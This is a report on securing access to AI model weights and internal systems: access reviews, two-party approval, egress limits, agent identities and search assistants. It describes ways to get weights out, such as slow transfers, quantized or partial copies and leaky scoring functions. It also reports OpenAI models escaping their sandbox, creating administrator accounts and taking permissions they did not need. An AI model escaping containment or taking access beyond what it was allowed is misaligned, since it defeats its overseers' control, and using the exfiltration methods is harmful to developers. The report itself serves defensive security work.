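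The main obstacle to reviewing access is the amount of work. If 1,000 employees hold 80 entitlements each, the company has 80,000 to review. Divided among 100 managers, that is 800 decisions each. At five seconds per decision, a manager needs 67 minutes. One minute is little time to find out what a storage bucket contains and whether someone still needs it, but even at that rate she needs over 13 hours per review, or more than 53 hours a year if the company reviews access every quarter. Most managers with other duties will spend much closer to five seconds on each decision.

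### Why reviewers approve too much

Baumer and colleagues tested how well people review permissions. They gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictitious marketing department and 160 permissions to review, half of which were excessive. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, a manager with 800 decisions would finish in 110 minutes.

The students did reasonably well. Half of all the permissions were excessive, compared with about a fifth of those the students kept. But they still approved too many, even though they had all the information they needed and no colleague to disappoint. Two of them accepted or rejected everything.

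The six fastest students, who finished in six minutes or less, did much worse than the rest. The study scored accuracy by averaging the share of needed permissions that people had with the share of unneeded ones that they lacked. The list scored 87.2 percent before review. The average student raised it to 91.2 percent, but the six fastest lowered it to 77.1 percent on average. Six people are too few to support an exact figure, and one blanket rejection would lower their average a lot. Among all the students, time spent had no significant relationship with accuracy.

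Real reviews probably go worse. Baumer and colleagues cite a case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) in which reviewers at a real organization revoked only 1.2 percent of what they looked at. If that rate applied to the invented developer, and the specialists were right that 22.8 percent of entitlements were excessive, each manager would have about 182 excessive entitlements on her list and revoke about ten. Even if all ten were correct, roughly 95 percent of the excess would remain. The two percentages come from different places, so this is only a rough illustration, but the gap between them is large.

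Managers have understandable reasons to approve access. A manager who wrongly removes a researcher's access will get a complaint within hours, and everyone will know whose decision it was. If the manager wrongly approves it, probably nothing will happen, and every earlier reviewer will have made the same mistake. Managers may also not understand what they are approving. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (*To Authorize or Not Authorize*, 2014) interviewed people who carry out reviews and found that technical complexity was among the main difficulties, along with the scale and frequency of the task, human error and unusual cases.

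Repeated reviews make this worse, because each approval makes the next one easier to justify. Meanwhile, the roles drift. The causes Kern lists include badly made changes, rules that no longer match people's responsibilities, and new permissions that are too generous. By the third or fourth review, a manager may be comparing a list she doesn't understand with a role that no longer describes the job.

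Better software speeds up access reviews more than it improves their accuracy. Jaferian and colleagues built a new review screen and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

### Asking managers fewer questions

Since reviewers have little time per decision, the most promising remedies give them fewer decisions to make.

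The system can remove unused access without a reviewer. If an employee hasn't used an entitlement for 90 days, the system warns her and then removes it, and she can ask for it back. If this applied to 30 of each person's 80 entitlements, the invented developer would remove 30,000 entitlements, and each manager's list would shrink from 800 to 500. The company has to exempt emergency access, which people may not use for a year and then need within minutes.

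This method cannot catch access that someone uses but shouldn't have. An employee who opens another team's files every month without a work reason will keep her access to them. A rule that removes unused access would presumably have let Linwei Ding keep access to everything he was copying from Google. Automatic scans and AI agents running under an employee's account can also make an entitlement look used when she doesn't need it.

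Companies can also limit manual reviews to high-risk access. The University of Utah's *IAM team rolling out user access reviews for high-risk apps* describes a quarterly review in which managers check only elevated access to a short list of high-risk applications. If five of each employee's 80 entitlements were high-risk, a manager at the invented developer would have 50 decisions to make, which would take less than an hour at a minute each. The danger is that a company will misclassify high-risk access. For example, permission to edit a project's member list may look clerical, but it can let the holder open every file in the project.

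Well-designed roles reduce the work further, because a manager can review the role instead of its contents. Suppose each employee has one function role, two project memberships and one exception. The manager then confirms four items per employee instead of 80, or 40 for a team of ten. The head of each function has to review what its role includes. With five roles of about 40 entitlements each, each function head also makes about 40 decisions, and is likely to understand the entitlements better than a line manager would. Function heads also need to be more careful, because a mistake affects everyone with the role.

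The benefit of changing the default answer is less clear. In a study by Baumer and colleagues, students whose form had "reject" preselected revoked about 77 permissions on average, compared with about 68 for students whose form had nothing selected, but they weren't significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest preselecting rejection for critical permissions and approval for harmless ones. Preselecting rejection seems reasonable for access to model weights, because a wrong approval may be irreversible, while a wrong rejection usually delays someone's work by a few hours. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Nexis, the company whose review software the study used, so an independent replication would be valuable.

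Reviewers can easily get around a requirement to give written reasons. One specialist told the researchers about a reviewer who had to enter a note for each permission and typed question marks in every field. A company can more usefully flag reviews that finish implausibly fast and ask a second person to look at them. It can also add a few obviously wrong entitlements to each list and send the list back if the manager approves them.

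## Granting access to model weights

Employees who work with a model's weights need access to them only some of the time. A developer can therefore require them to request access each time, have a colleague approve the request, and end the access after a few hours. These steps obstruct most people who have stolen an employee's account. They do much less to stop an authorized employee who wants to take a copy, so the developer also has to limit what employees can do with the weights during that access.

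### One request, step by step

Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, a researcher who needs to open a checkpoint, perhaps to find out why a model's behavior changed partway through training, first authenticates with a physical security key. The key protects against phishing because a fake login page can't capture anything reusable from it. She then provides a justification, and a second person must authorize the request when she makes it. If that person agrees, the system gives her access to the weights for a limited period, then revokes it automatically.

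An attacker who has stolen only an employee's password cannot get past the security key. One who controls her laptop can wait until she uses the key, but must then give a reason for access that convinces a colleague. RAND proposes making this second attack harder by requiring staff to use the key again before any sensitive action if they last used it more than about a minute ago.

Anthropic leaves out several details that determine how strict the system is, including how long a grant lasts, who may approve it and how often approvers refuse. A "limited" grant could last two hours or two weeks. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work still to do, without saying whether any of them affected access to the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) had discussed two-party control almost two years earlier.

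### OpenAI's version and later statements

In June 2024, AccessManager handled requests for weights at OpenAI in a similar way.

| | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | Microsoft's login service, with checks based on risk | Physical security key |
| Giving a reason | Not mentioned | Required |
| Approval | More than one approver, chosen under a policy | A second person, at the time of the request |
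| End of access | Expires after a set period unless renewed | Times out automatically |
| Outgoing data | Only to listed destinations | Limits on the rate, still preliminary |

OpenAI requires approval from several people, but the approval covers a storage account, which may hold many checkpoints, so the requirement may not be stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI also didn't say whether renewing a grant required new approval. If renewal didn't require it, expiry dates would do little to limit how long employees kept access.

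Later statements from the two companies add little about how staff request access to weights. In an undated statement about its partnerships with governments, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval." A company could keep that promise even if one manager could approve all access.

Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its protections will be at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026, though the methods may change. Its newer goals put more emphasis on monitoring staff. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft and of worrying behavior by insiders.

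### How much expiry gains

Suppose 60 people at a developer work with the weights. If all of them have standing access, their accounts can reach the weights for a total of 60 × 720 = 43,200 person-hours in a 30-day month. If each person instead gets six two-hour grants that month, the total is 60 × 6 × 2 = 720 person-hours, so on average one account has access at a time instead of 60.

A thief who takes over one of these accounts and has only minutes before the owner notices has a 1 in 60 chance of having access to the weights. But malware can stay on a laptop for weeks, so a thief may be able to wait for the next grant. If the researcher's grants are evenly spaced, one starts every five days, and the average wait is about two and a half days. The thief then has at most two hours of access, during which the researcher is probably at her desk.

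Expiry barely hinders a dishonest employee. She has 12 hours of access a month and can choose when to request them. At one gigabit per second, she could copy 900 gigabytes in a single two-hour grant. She must leave a record each time with her name and a reason, which may deter her or help investigators later.

The records also make monitoring easier, which Anthropic counts among the benefits. A security analyst can read the 360 requests that the 60 people make each month, about 12 a day. If the logs show somebody opening the weights outside an approved period, the analyst knows that something is wrong. With standing access, she would have to pick out the suspicious hours from 43,200 permitted ones.

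These figures assume that access ends when the grant does. If the system checks the grant only when a program opens the file, a program that opens it in the grant's last minute can keep reading for days. Training runs last for weeks, so they need their own identities, and the two-hour limit can apply only to people.

### How much a second approver gains

Suppose again that each account has an independent 1 percent chance per year of being compromised. If a requester has one fixed approver, the chance that both their accounts are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. If any of 20 people can approve her request, the attacker needs to compromise only one of them. The chance that at least one of the 20 accounts is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, so the combined chance is about 0.18 percent. That is 18 times higher than with one fixed approver, but still far lower than the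 1 percent chance with no approval.

An attacker probably doesn't care which of the 60 people's accounts opens the weights, so the company's overall risk is higher.

| Who must approve | Attacker controls enough accounts, for one given requester | For at least one of 60 requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 45% |
| One fixed approver for everyone | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Any one of 20 separate approvers | 0.18% | 8.2% |

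A single approver for the whole company looks best in the table but would have to handle all 360 requests a month, about 17 every working day, and no request could be approved when that person was ill. Twenty approvers would handle 18 a month each. The developer can get most of both advantages by having the system pick one of the 20 at random for each request. A single fraudulent request then has a 1 percent chance of reaching an account the attacker controls. The attacker can try again, but each failed attempt shows an honest colleague a request that makes no sense.

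#### When the two accounts aren't independent

A phishing campaign that targets many employees at once can eliminate the benefit of requiring a second person's approval. Suppose the only danger is a campaign that has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of compromising each employee's account. Each account still has a 1 percent risk, but the chance of losing both the requester's account and a fixed approver's is 0.5 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the accounts were compromised independently. If any one of 20 people can approve the request, the chance of losing the requester's account and at least one approver's is almost exactly 1 percent, the same as with no approval requirement.

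Campaigns like this are cheap. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past common forms of multi-factor authentication for $400 a month. Security keys defeat most such attacks, which is a good reason to require them for approvers as well as requesters. But employees' accounts can still share other weaknesses. In the 2022 breach of Uber, an attacker who had tricked an employee used the stolen credentials to get into the company's security software and run code on other machines. At an AI developer, an attacker who got into the software that manages every laptop could control both the requester's and the approver's. An approver who uses a separate, locked-down device would be harder to compromise this way.

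Approving requests out of habit has a similar effect. The table assumes that an honest approver always recognizes a fraudulent request. If honest approvers instead approved nine in ten fraudulent requests, the risk for one requester with a fixed approver would rise from 0.01 percent to about 0.9 percent. Approvers have little reason to refuse when a colleague they know gives a plausible explanation, such as debugging a failed job. The system could help them check that explanation by showing whether the job existed and had failed.

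Collusion requires no technical skill. A requester who can choose among 20 approvers can pick the friend who asks the fewest questions, and the friend need not know about the theft. At Google, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him, a much more unusual favor than approving a routine request. Choosing approvers at random also helps here, since a dishonest researcher can't arrange in advance who will get her request. RAND's third level goes further and requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. Security staff are less likely to be the researcher's friends, but RAND acknowledges that the review may cause a significant delay.

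### Emergency access

The servers that run a model for customers may fail at night, when the usual approvers are asleep. Many companies prepare for such emergencies with break-glass access, an account or sealed credential that skips the normal approval and triggers an alarm when used. Neither Anthropic's description nor OpenAI's covers this kind of access.

The developer can avoid much of the danger by deciding in advance what an emergency requires. Engineers can usually fix an outage by restarting servers or undoing a recent change, neither of which requires reading the weights. The emergency account could allow only those actions. For the rare fault that does require opening the weights, the developer could keep two approvers on call, which costs money but preserves the second approval. After each use of the emergency account, the developer should replace the credential and have someone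 who wasn't involved read the log.

If the emergency account had broader access, an attacker could choose when to exploit it by causing an outage, during which staff expect the alarm and may ignore it. Using the account for only a few hours a year would offer little protection, because those hours would have the fewest checks.

RAND's higher security levels leave less room for emergency exceptions. SL3 requires that nobody be able to bypass multi-party approval for changes to security-relevant code, whether through a "force submit" button, direct access to the files or a known flaw. SL5 allows no recovery system for the keys that decrypt the weights, so losing a key means permanently losing the data it protects. For a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, this presumably makes sense only if the developer has other copies under separate keys. RAND would also bar engineers from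 connecting an outside device to an isolated network, even to diagnose a critical failure. A company that sells round-the-clock access to its models would find that hard to accept, because customers might lose service while staff traveled to the site.

### Administrators of the approval system

Someone who runs the permission system for model weights can grant herself access to them. She could add an account she controls to the list of approvers, reduce the number of required approvals from two to one, or extend a grant from two hours to two years. A cloud administrator might bypass the request system and attach the disk that holds the weights to another machine.

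The natural remedy is to require a second person for changes to the approval system too. RAND counts code and settings that affect security as sensitive items, and from SL3 it requires at least two people to approve an update. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. This gives other engineers a working day to notice and block a malicious change. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose a change at midnight and approve it a minute later. But the delay also holds up urgent security repairs, unless the company makes an exception that an attacker could also use.

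OpenAI required more than one approval to merge changes into the infrastructure code it deployed. Automated checks also enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day. If that configuration included the approver list, an administrator's unauthorized edit to the list might have lasted only a few hours, though that can still be enough time to copy a model.

Anthropic's report describes extra reviews for "some changes" to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Each change carries a cryptographic signature that shows who made it, and designated teams own the critical parts. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is sensible for most code, but a one-line change that adds someone to an approver list can look routine, so the company has to mark such files as sensitive in advance.

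Encryption helps protect the weights from the cloud administrator. If the weights stay encrypted on disk and a different team runs the system that releases the keys, the administrator can copy the file but can't read it, and the key team has the keys but not the file. To steal readable weights, the two would have to cooperate, or an attacker would have to compromise both. RAND's fourth security level protects logs in a similar way, by sending them over a one-way hardware link to a separate network where an administrator can't erase them.

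### Using the weights without copying them

All these controls determine who can access the weights. Once the researcher has access, the harm she can do depends on what the system lets her do with them. At SL3 and above, RAND therefore forbids even authorized users from reading the weights directly, and it offers three designs for the copy-resistant interfaces they use instead.

In the most restrictive design, researchers can use only functions that the security team has reviewed. They run the model by sending it text and getting text back. They can also fine-tune it by sending data forward through the model and sending gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights, back through it. Researchers never see the weights, even when fine-tuning changes them.

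Safe functions are hard to design because small disclosures can add up over many calls. If a function returns a single weight, someone can call it once for every weight and assemble the whole model. RAND gives the less obvious example of a function that runs the model and scores the result by any formula the user supplies. An engineer could choose formulas whose scores reveal the weights bit by bit. The security team therefore has to assess what a function would reveal if called a billion times, as well as once.

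RAND's second design gives researchers more freedom by letting them run any code on the machine that holds the weights, but it limits how much data can leave that machine. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, for up to about 50 accounts. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a one-terabyte model.

That figure is too reassuring, because a thief doesn't need the whole model. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, so a thief could discard three quarters of a model stored at 16 bits per weight. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts," and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these reductions would shrink a one-terabyte model to 62.5 gigabytes. One researcher would still need more than five years to take that much, but five who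 colluded would need about a year, and 50 little over a month. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

The third design puts no limit on what researchers can do but confines them to an isolated room. The computers have no outside connection, and guards make sure nobody carries electronics in or out, so researchers can leave with only what they remember or write down. This suits the most unpredictable work, but the company has to build and guard the rooms, and people have to travel to them.

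RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code under an output limit and at most 50 work with the weights in isolation. Only 20 could make full copies, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Some experts RAND consulted thought that weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. Restricted interfaces ease this conflict by letting many people use the weights while only a few can copy them.

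The first design would hardly affect someone who tests a model by asking it questions, but it would hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings. RAND found that much of the popular software for that research needs full access to the weights. A developer would have to rewrite those tools, give the researchers an output quota or send them to the isolated room. Some of these researchers work on detecting deception and other dangerous behavior, so slowing them down would also set back safety work.

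#### Isolation in practice

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its roadmap, records the company's approach to isolation. In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a small imitation of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. By May, it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On October 19, it reported that it had built prototypes and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had put little effort into the matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future."

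These statements are compatible because running a finished model is repetitive work that needs only text to go in and out, while research needs constant access to new code and data. Anthropic hasn't published how much its prototypes reduced productivity, and other developers would need that figure to judge whether isolation is practical for research.

Anthropic also listed a feasibility study of confidential computing as a candidate project in February 2026, but it chose other projects in April. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only approved code there. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that this was an important next step, although the versions for AI chips didn't yet withstand physical attacks.

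### Limiting how fast data can leave

Egress bandwidth limits cap the rate at which data can leave the secure environment. They apply to every sender, so they constrain even a researcher who has a valid key and a legitimate, properly approved reason for access. Transferring one terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

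The smaller copies described above would leave much faster.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model at 16 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The whole model at 4 bits per weight | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 14 hours |

At 10 megabits per second, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft but doesn't prevent one. Nine days is enough time if an analyst checks the traffic every morning, but a thief who starts on Friday evening could have the smallest copy before anyone returns on Monday. RAND's fourth level is far stricter, allowing no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size to leave in a year across all connections. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second.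 At that rate, the smallest copy would take 15 months.

How low a developer can set a bandwidth limit depends on the work a cluster does. A cluster that only answers questions can run under a fairly low limit because text is tiny compared with weights. At four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 300,000 tokens per second. A limit of 13 kilobits per second would allow about 400, too few for a busy commercial service. Researchers who move checkpoints and large result files between clusters would reach either limit within minutes.

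This may explain part of the "heated debate" over rate limits that RAND reports among its experts. Some said the limits were extremely useful and needn't interfere much with legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and severely harmed that work. The first view is plausible for servers that handle only text, and the second for open-ended research.

Anthropic called its bandwidth limits "preliminary" in May 2025. It described them as its most unusual and experimental control, whereas two-party approval followed established practice elsewhere. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even someone who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It also reported that setting the limits had helped immediately by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

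The research environment OpenAI described in 2024 blocked all outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. Such a list stops a thief from sending weights to an unknown server, but it doesn't help if an approved destination also accepts uploads from private accounts. Ding used a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The list works best combined with a rate limit, which would have slowed a large transfer to that account, although Ding's few thousand pages would have passed easily.

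#### What the limit doesn't stop

A bandwidth limit covers only the connections where the developer has installed it. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a terabyte out of the building on a disk, and copies at a cloud partner need separate limits. The developer also needs at least one fast route for moving full models to new data centers, and a well-informed thief would try to use it. An administrator who can change the limit in software can remove it temporarily. RAND therefore recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at SL4, for example with cables that can't carry data faster than the limit allows.

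Someone can evade a limit that relies on alarms by sending data slowly. If the limit is 10 megabits per second, a transfer at a tenth of that rate may look like ordinary background traffic, and it would move a terabyte in 93 days. Software that judges each day separately could miss it, so the developer has to add up what each person and machine sends over months.

A limit on outbound data doesn't stop small secrets, which pass through immediately. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from an old backup, needs only the 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long. Training methods fit in a short document. The limit also doesn't prevent sabotage, because a person can alter the weights or the training code without taking anything out.

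An egress limit also does not prevent someone from misusing a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic received a tip that a few contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. The contractors needed only the model's answers, which an egress limit has to let through.

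## Limiting the permissions of AI agents and service accounts that work for employees

The contractors who reached Mythos Preview used an API key. Much of the work at an AI developer depends on software credentials like this, because employees seldom open a checkpoint or dataset by hand. Instead, they start a program that runs with either their permissions or its own.

### How access passes from a person to a program

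When a researcher is logged in and runs a script to compare two checkpoints, the script works under her identity and can open whatever she can. If she wants it to run every night, she won't be there to touch her security key, so the company creates a service account, an identity for software instead of a person. The script logs in to the account with a stored key, a long string of characters kept in a file or, preferably, in a separate system that releases it only to approved programs.

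Anyone who copies the stored key can use it at any hour. Anyone who can edit the script can do whatever the service account can do, even without permission to open a checkpoint herself. A list of people with access to the weights is therefore incomplete unless it includes everyone who can change a program that reads them. This may be a problem at OpenAI. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of the Reuters investigation, unnamed sources said that researchers often changed some internal testing tools without rigorously checking each change for security. It is unclear what those tools could open.

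It is harder to predict what access an AI agent will need than what an ordinary script will need. A programmer decides in advance what a script will read, so a reviewer can work out its permissions from the code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did. An agent is a model that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, such as running commands, reading files and calling other services. Its choices depend partly on text it comes across as it works, and an attacker may have planted instructions in that text.

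Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI agents already do much of their internal coding. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's internal code. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

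### Whose identity the agent uses

The company can let an agent act as the employee who started it, or give the agent an identity of its own.

An agent that acts as the employee is easy to set up and can't open anything she couldn't open herself. But if she holds 80 entitlements and the task requires three, the agent has 77 it doesn't need. The logs show only her name, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether she or the agent deleted a file. Someone who hijacks the agent can also pose as her. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product OpenAI sells to the public. Combined with a hijacking attack on the agent, the flaws let the testers control the computer systems it could access and impersonate the user on other websites where she had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure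 AI systems* (2025) puts the success rate of the full attack at about 50 percent.

If an AI agent has its own identity, the logs can distinguish its actions from the employee's, and the company can disable it without locking out the employee. Okta, which sells identity software, recommends this design, with permissions that are narrow, temporary and reassessed as risks change. Without separate identities, one agent account can end up serving everybody. According to hoop.dev, another vendor, developers who build agents with OpenAI's toolkit usually run them under a single service account with broad rights to read and change databases, storage and internal systems, though it gives no figures for how common this is.

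When an agent serves several employees through one shared account, that account needs every permission that any of them needs. If 50 employees each work with ten datasets, four common to everyone and six used by no one else, the account must reach 4 + 50 × 6 = 304 datasets. Unless another control restricts access, each employee can then reach all 304 through the agent instead of ten.

| | Agent acts as the employee | Agent has its own identity |
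|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Logs mix her actions with the agent's | Logs separate them, but must also record who started the agent |
| Ease of removal | Ends when her access ends; hard to stop separately | Easy to stop separately; may keep running after she leaves |
| Risk of excess access | Everything she can open | Small if each task has its own identity; large if many people share one |

A developer can combine the two designs by giving each agent its own identity, recording the employee it works for, and allowing the agent to do only what both are permitted to do. If the agent's role has 12 entitlements, the employee has 80, and nine appear in both sets, the agent gets those nine. The agent stops working when either it or the employee loses access. This suits a short coding task, but it would interrupt a nightly job whenever the job's author changed teams, so permanent jobs still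 need service accounts with named owners.

Agents can also start other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI described tests of an internal model under updated safeguards. The remaining failures, all of which OpenAI classified as low severity, included the model opening a nested coding session with elevated permissions it didn't need, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The permission system can prevent this by giving each new session no more permissions than the session that opened it.

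### Assistants that can read more than the person asking

When an employee asks an internal search assistant a question, a search program finds relevant passages in an index of company documents and copies them into the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. If the search program runs under an account that can read everything, a salesperson can ask about an unreleased model and get an answer drawn from files she is not allowed to open. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

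Checking the employee's entitlements at each retrieval, before any text reaches the model, is safer than telling the model to keep secrets. Once a passage is in the model's input, a cleverly worded question may get it out. With the check in place, the assistant passes the employee's identity along with the search, the document system drops whatever the employee couldn't open directly, and the model answers from the rest. The system should drop the titles of those documents too, since a title such as "Plan to acquire" followed by a company's name reveals the plan.

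The check has to use current permissions. If an index keeps a copy of the permissions and refreshes it at midnight, an employee who leaves a project at 9 a.m. can search the project's documents for another 15 hours. Checking each document's permissions in the original system avoids this gap but takes time. Checking 200 candidate documents one after another, at five milliseconds each, adds a second to every answer. A company might accept the nightly copy for ordinary documents and check restricted ones live.

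Saved answers can expose restricted information even when the assistant uses a live permission check. If the assistant saves an answer it wrote for a project member and reuses it when an outsider asks the same question, the outsider learns what the source documents say without retrieving them. Posting an answer in a channel with 300 members has the same effect. The company can treat each saved answer as a new document with the strictest label among its sources, and check the access of everyone who will read an answer as well as the person who asked.

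Some assistants need wider access than any ordinary employee has. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a single unnamed source who claims that OpenAI's security team uses one to look for leakers. The team reportedly gives it a news article about the company, and the assistant, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them. Restricting it to what one investigator can normally open would defeat its purpose. But anyone who can use it can in effect read everything it reads, so its list of users should be as short as the list of custodians for the model weights.

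### Permitted reads that add up to a secret

Checking every retrieval doesn't stop an employee from combining documents she is allowed to read. In an invented example, a cluster dashboard shows that a project has reserved 20,000 chips. The on-call schedule shows that its training run lasts 90 days. A hardware guide says each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

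20,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is the amount of computing used for an unreleased model, which a rival would like to know and the company may well classify as restricted. The employee is entitled to open all three pages, but none of them contains that figure.

An employee could calculate the size of the next model by hand, but with an AI assistant she only has to ask. Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for information about OpenAI executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, which would be a similar kind of search.

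The company can list the answers that would do the most harm, work out which combinations of sources lead to them, and restrict one source in each combination. Reviewing every combination in advance is impractical, since even 30 sources form 4,060 sets of three. Here it would be enough to hide the number of chips from people outside the project, which would inconvenience few of them. The log should also keep all the retrievals for a question together, so an analyst can see what the employee was assembling. Grouping them this way won't catch someone who spreads her questions over several weeks.

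### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since described changes to its models' permissions, credentials and network access.

OpenAI has said least about permissions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, lists reducing "standing privileges" and removing potentially vulnerable shared services among the changes to its research environment. It doesn't give the number of privileges before or after the reduction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, adds that research models run in sandboxes (confined environments) that restrict their privileges, inside virtual machines that separate them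 from the underlying computer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in training get the browsers and coding tools they need and may communicate only with agents they are authorized to contact.

OpenAI's August technical report on the incident describes a credential for an internal service that many research jobs shared by design. OpenAI removed it from new jobs on July 5 and 6, after earlier misuse, but this didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face less than a week later. After the break-in, OpenAI also began replacing the encryption keys for the checkpoints of the model family involved. It deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, all of which would have been missing from an inventory that lists only the accounts people have requested.

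OpenAI made its largest changes to network access. It first blocked all outgoing connections from the research jobs' environment. It then began limiting research clusters to approved destinations and preventing high-risk jobs from reaching the live internet, directly or through other services. Some of this work was still under way when it wrote the report. After a model in training gained limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post. It resumed on October 1 with no live internet access in frontier training.

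OpenAI had kept a few apparently harmless connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that when OpenAI set its own agents to attack these connections, in almost every one the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. A permission to write to a log may therefore allow more access than its name suggests, and only testing will show how much.

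On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, which gives each research job its own identity. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID. The job sends this ID with every request for model output, and the system running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room starts refusing the job's requests within 35 seconds of receiving the order. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. Jobs in which models act as agents also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.

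Control Room cuts off the model's output but does not remove entitlements, so a credential that an agent has already copied elsewhere would presumably keep working until someone replaced it.

Nearly all these changes apply to models in training and testing. IT之家 reports that once a model is deployed internally, staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and on controls in the surrounding software, and it says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It is unclear whether these assistants work under the employee's identity or their own. The changes therefore provide little evidence about the risk from an employee who asks an assistant for information she isn't allowed to see.

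Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of what its internal agents may open. Most other published advice comes from vendors. Netwrix's *OpenAI and the environment AI inherits* points out that a model connected to a company's systems inherits permissions that already exist there. It recommends reviewing access before connecting a model, starting with administrators' credentials, sensitive data and service accounts without a clear owner. Netwrix sells tools for this kind of review, but the order makes sense because an agent will find a forgotten permission much sooner than an employee would.

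### Using AI to find excess access

Developers also use models to look for permissions that people and programs shouldn't have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company uses its models to find "overly privileged identities," along with misconfigured systems and other openings for attackers. He doesn't say how many such identities the models have found.

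OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* does give figures for a company-wide security effort in which agents looked for flaws and wrote fixes. All of them are self-reported, and none is specifically about permissions:

- more than 250 people took part, covering over 100 service areas;
- the company closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day;
- agents found that 37 percent of findings were duplicates;
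- teams accepted ownership of 90.6 percent of issues after routing;
- 0.81 percent of findings were false positives after testing in a running system.

The low false-positive rate probably wouldn't carry over to finding excess permissions. An agent can test a software flaw by exploiting it in a copy of the system, but opening a file shows only that the account has access, not that the job requires it. Someone who knows the job still has to judge that, so the ownership figure may be more useful than the false-positive rate for access reviews.

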